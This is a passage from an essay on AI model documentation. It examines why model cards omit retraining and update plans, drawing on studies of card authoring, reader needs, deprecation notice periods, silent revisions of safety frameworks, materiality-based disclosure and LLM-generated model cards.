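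Regulators could also receive more reports than they can read. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If ten developers each made three reportable changes a week, the office would receive 1,560 reports a year, or about 43 for each member of the unit. Staff could easily miss a serious change among hundreds of reports about tone and formatting.

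These are good objections to requiring a full report for every change, but not to requiring a short record. A developer could fix a fault immediately and, a few days later, publish a dated entry identifying the snapshot, the component changed and the reason. It would repeat its safety tests only for larger changes, perhaps using triggers like those Abraham and Bucknall propose. California already lets developers report safety incidents and framework changes after they happen. Neither California nor New York requires such a record for model changes, but New York's office could consider requiring one under its rulemaking power.

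## Why retraining and update plans are left out

Developers could publish their retraining plans voluntarily, but model cards rarely have a section for them. Researchers have watched people write model cards and tested how well readers understand them, but none of these studies asked developers why they leave out retraining plans, so every explanation is at least partly inference.

### How people write model cards

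In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2022), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues gave a notebook (a file that mixes code with notes) and an unfinished model card to 16 people who had built and shared models. Three statements in the card did not match the code. Each person spent about 20 minutes choosing between two models and completing the card, then about 20 more building a new model and updating the card. Half used DocML, a tool that lists the standard headings beside the code, explains what belongs under each, and links parts of the card to the code they describe.

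Three of the eight people with the tool added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race, compared with none of the eight without it. If the tool had made no difference, all three would have been in the group with the tool about one time in ten by chance. A technical fault kept one of the three from using the tool until the end of the second task. The result is therefore only weak evidence that people write more about a topic when a template prompts them to.

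The tool did not help people notice the outdated statements. Each group had eight people, and each person had three outdated statements to correct. The group with the tool corrected nine of the 24 and the group without it corrected ten, so most people left two of the three errors in place. They had little time and nobody had told them about the errors, but maintaining the card was part of their task. An engineer who changes a model in the middle of other work would probably miss at least as many.

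### What readers look for

Many readers have trouble with much more basic information than update plans. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 10 experts, and 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no formal training in it. The analysts thought aloud as they read the standard card for a small language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Almost half could not correctly say what the model did.

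The analysts then tried an interactive card with a short summary, charts and a box for testing their own sentences. Eighteen found it easier to understand than the standard card, though they had all read the standard card first and so already knew something about the model. They wanted a quick answer about the model's purpose and a card they could share with colleagues. One said they would lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds. Future updates were not a main theme of the interviews, but the analysts had little reason to ask about them because the model was a fixed file that anyone could download.

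In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested whether a short document helps people make a decision. They asked 235 people to write two emails, each for or against a supermarket's use of an AI system. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout and the other read number plates in the car park. Each person used a short card for one email and a full report for the other.

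| Readers | Email quality with the report (out of 5) | With the card | Time with the report | With the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Two of the researchers scored the emails without knowing which document each writer had used. They gave credit for discussing risks and safeguards, which the card displays prominently, so the scoring may have favoured the card. Some participants also found the card too simple for a complex decision. All the participants were deciding whether to adopt a system, not whether to keep it after an update.

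In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) studied what people need from published test results. Between February and April 2026 they interviewed 12 people (10, according to the abstract) in technical and policy jobs. Nearly all the technical people wanted enough detail to rerun a test. The policy people wanted to know who had reported a result and what to conclude from it.

### The next update does not exist yet

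Developers usually publish a card on the day they release a model, when the staff writing it have just finished testing. Bhat and colleagues also reviewed published cards and concluded that documentation was "an afterthought at best". There is strong evidence that developers write cards for a release, but this doesn't fully explain why the cards contain no plans, because developers already know some things about a model's future on release day, such as the earliest date they will retire it. The template may matter too, since Mitchell and colleagues included no heading for planned updates, and people may not think to write about a topic without one.

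A developer may also not have decided what its next round of training will involve. OpenAI's original card for GPT-4o could not have described the reward signal behind the April 2025 failure, but it could have stated who would approve a new signal and which tests they would repeat first. Much of an update policy can be written before anyone knows what the next update will contain:

| What the developer can't know on release day | What it can state anyway |
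|---|---|
| What the next update will change | Which changes to the weights, system prompt, filters or routing will lead to new tests |
| How the next version will score | Which tests it will repeat, and what result would stop the release |
| When a fault will need an urgent fix | Who can approve the fix, and how soon the company will announce it |
| When a better model will replace this one | How much notice customers will get |

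Companies already make some promises of this kind on their deprecation pages, which list models due for retirement. OpenAI usually gives six months' notice of a shutdown but may give as little as two weeks for a preview model, according to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026). Anthropic promises at least 60 days.

Developers' safety frameworks also contain conditional plans. The 12 developers' frameworks that Zhu (2026) collected in *Silent Revision* set thresholds for dangerous abilities, commit the company to testing whether a model has crossed them, and specify what the company will do if it has. A company that can write such a plan can write a similar one for changes to a system prompt. Uncertainty about future training is therefore a good reason to leave out the content of the next update, but not the procedure for it.

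### Different teams may control different parts

The people who write a model card may not control the system prompt or the filters. Bhat and colleagues cite interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, which suggested that data scientists often had little contact with the teams that used their models. They recommend that data scientists not write model cards alone.

Information about changes is scattered. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1, it warned in a prompting guide that customers would need to do "some prompt migration", that is, rewrite instructions designed for older models. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the makers of a business search tool used that guide to rewrite their prompts. A customer who read only the model's test results could have missed the warning. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) notes that the weights, prompts and safety filters behind an alias can all change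 without notice. If a different team manages each of these, a card's author would need to get plans from all three.

But large developers already collect material from many teams for a system card, and whoever collects it could also ask each team what would make it change its part of the system. The interviews also predate today's chatbots and do not show how OpenAI or Anthropic divides the work. Applying this explanation to those companies is therefore an inference, and the evidence for it is moderate at best.

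### Secrecy and freedom to change course

Zhu's study is the best evidence that companies want to remain free to change their plans. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions of safety frameworks and checked whether the companies identified each important change in their own accounts of the revisions. They did not clearly identify 64% of the changes, including 30% that they did not mention even in general terms. About 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment.

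Zhu used the direction of the changes to compare two possible causes. If the people who write these accounts don't know about everything their colleagues have changed, they should miss strengthenings about as often as weakenings. If the company wants to look more committed than it is, the accounts should miss weakenings more often. The accounts failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings, which supports the second cause, though the first may also contribute. The writers may also have chosen to lead with good news, without meaning to hide anything.

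The study is limited because an AI system did the first round of coding and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Zhu also excluded system cards because they describe a model at one point in time. A company that often weakens its written commitments would plausibly be reluctant to add new ones about updates, but this is an inference.

Secrecy is a weaker explanation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a trade-off between openness, which helps outsiders hold a company to account, and secrecy, which keeps information from people who would use it to cause harm. Announcing when a safety filter will be replaced might help attackers plan around the date, and competitors could learn something from a detailed training schedule. But both would learn very little from a plan for reviews and repeated tests, like the maintenance part of a reward report, and some hosting companies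 already publish more technical details, such as numerical precision.

### Legal exposure

A written plan could create legal risk. Suppose a company promises to repeat its safety tests within a week of every update and then takes ten days. A customer might claim that the company misled them, and a regulator might ask why it broke its promise. California can already penalise a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to promise less or nothing at all.

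This explanation is almost entirely inference. No developer appears to have given it as a reason, and cards left out update plans years before the new AI laws took effect, though older laws against misleading customers may have had a similar influence. Companies also manage the risk in other documents with phrases such as "at least" and lists of exceptions, as OpenAI does in its policy on notice periods.

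The law can also lead companies to make commitments. Zhu found that Anthropic promises in its Frontier Compliance Framework to publish a changelog and its reasons for the changes within 30 days of a material update. The wording closely follows California's law. But Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the website that hosted them, so readers could not check the changelog against the original texts.

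### Do readers want a plan?

Developers may leave out update plans because few readers ask for them. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reviewed 18 popular model cards on Hugging Face and found that their main features helped people understand a model, try it, trace it to related work and cite it. This shows what popular cards offer, but people may have chosen the models for reasons other than their cards. People who download a model can also keep the same version, so an update plan matters less to them than to a chatbot company's customers.

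Kim studied how customers respond when a provider gives them a plan for retiring a model, by searching public GitHub projects for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An estimated 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown date. Many developers apparently ignored the notice or never saw it. For instance, an email warning might have gone to a contractor who had set up the account. Several developers learned of a retirement only from an error message.

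The 82% figure probably overstates the disruption. Of the late replacements that human reviewers confirmed, they classed only 40% as repairs to a working product. Kim also searched for an error message that appears when a model is no longer available, a search that would tend to find late changes.

Longer notice seems to help. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice of its retirements, and 89% of affected projects made the change late. When OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, a service for building chatbots, only about 13% were late. Kim estimates that doubling the notice reduces the odds of a late change by roughly 60%. But developers may also have planned ahead because replacing the Assistants API required rewriting code rather than changing a model's name. And even with six months' notice, 97% of changes away from one OpenAI preview model came late.

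Only about 8% of projects that named a replacement switched to another provider. A company that gives short notice therefore loses few customers, which may help explain why demand for better plans has so little effect. People also tend to discover they care about updates after a bad one, as GPT-4o's users did in April 2025. There is moderate evidence that readers rarely ask for plans, but only weak evidence that they would not use them.

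### What automatic card writing can and can't supply

If the main obstacle were the work of writing, language models could remove much of it. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, built a tool called MCGenie that writes a card from a model's files and any associated research paper. When it can't find what a section needs, it is supposed to write "Insufficient information". They compared its cards for 48 Hugging Face models with the cards people had written:

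| Section | Empty in the human-written cards | Empty in the generated cards |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Main intended uses | 0 | 0 |
| How the developer prepared the training data | 20 | 7 |
| Licence | 14 | 25 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |
| Recommendations | 3 | 11 |

The tool was good at finding technical details that people had left out. It was worse at caveats and recommendations, which depend on judgement. A jury of language models found no factual errors in 26 of the 48 cards. Of the errors in the other cards, about 60% contradicted the source the card cited, and about 23% were invented claims. Toma and colleagues also selected popular models with long, detailed cards, so the tool might do worse on models with less documentation.

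A second, much larger test of automatic writing, *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), had ten language models write cards about models and datasets from research papers, using 2,541 sets of documents. On average, the models filled more than 70% of the expected fields for basic details and performance, but less than half of those for ethics and maintenance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to missing information in the sources. But when they gave a model the code repositories and Hugging Face pages as well as the paper, its cards barely improved. They concluded that the model had trouble finding and combining facts spread through long documents.

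A better model could overcome that difficulty, but it still couldn't supply a missing plan. If a developer has never decided when it will retrain its chatbot, a generator that reads every page the developer has published should leave the field empty. Writing "the model will receive regular updates" may sound harmless, but the generator would be making it up, and a customer might rely on it. A generator used inside the company could draft the section from private planning documents, but only if a plan exists and someone has authority to publish it. Zhang and colleagues advise treating generated cards as drafts for people to check.

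The website that Reuel and colleagues built has a similar gap. It collects test results automatically and has an optional field for whether a model or test is still in use, out of date or replaced. Developers have to fill in this field themselves because software can't do it from the sources. It was empty in every record the researchers counted, which may be partly because the site was new.

### Starting with the reader's decision

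Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should first name the readers of each report and the decisions those readers face, then publish what is "material". In financial reporting, information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the main readers' decisions. They also want companies to report on a regular schedule and use the same methods each year, so readers can see changes.

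Partnership on AI, a non-profit, has published draft recommendations, based on materiality, to help companies decide what to disclose about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope has it as a client, so neither is a neutral judge of the recommendations.

For some readers, the approach would make it hard to leave out update plans. A hospital that signs a three-year contract for a chatbot is in effect choosing every version the developer will serve in that time. It needs to know how much notice it will get before an update, which tests the developer will repeat and whether it can refuse the update. Each of these could change its decision, even though nobody yet knows what the updates will contain.

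Organisations that use models have begun to write their own documents to inform their decisions. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025) describes how Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university of applied sciences, wrote its own model cards because providers' system cards did not meet its needs. Fontys ICT uses the cards to decide which models to make available and to help people choose between them. It had not yet tested whether the cards led to better choices.

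The main objection is that naming an audience can narrow what a company publishes. Allison-Hope and Wallace acknowledge that one report can't serve everyone and that different readers find different things material. Benchmark results may matter to a researcher but mean little to an investor, so a company writing for investors could leave them out. Companies might never name people harmed by a chatbot as an audience. The company would also judge what is material, which raises the same problem as letting developers decide which modifications are substantial.

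Reuel and colleagues avoid some of this narrowing by showing the same records in two views. The default view gives policy readers a plain summary, for example that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model. Researchers can switch to a view that lists the missing settings. A developer could do the same with updates by giving a hospital a one-page plan and making the full changelog and test results available so anyone can check whether the developer followed the plan.
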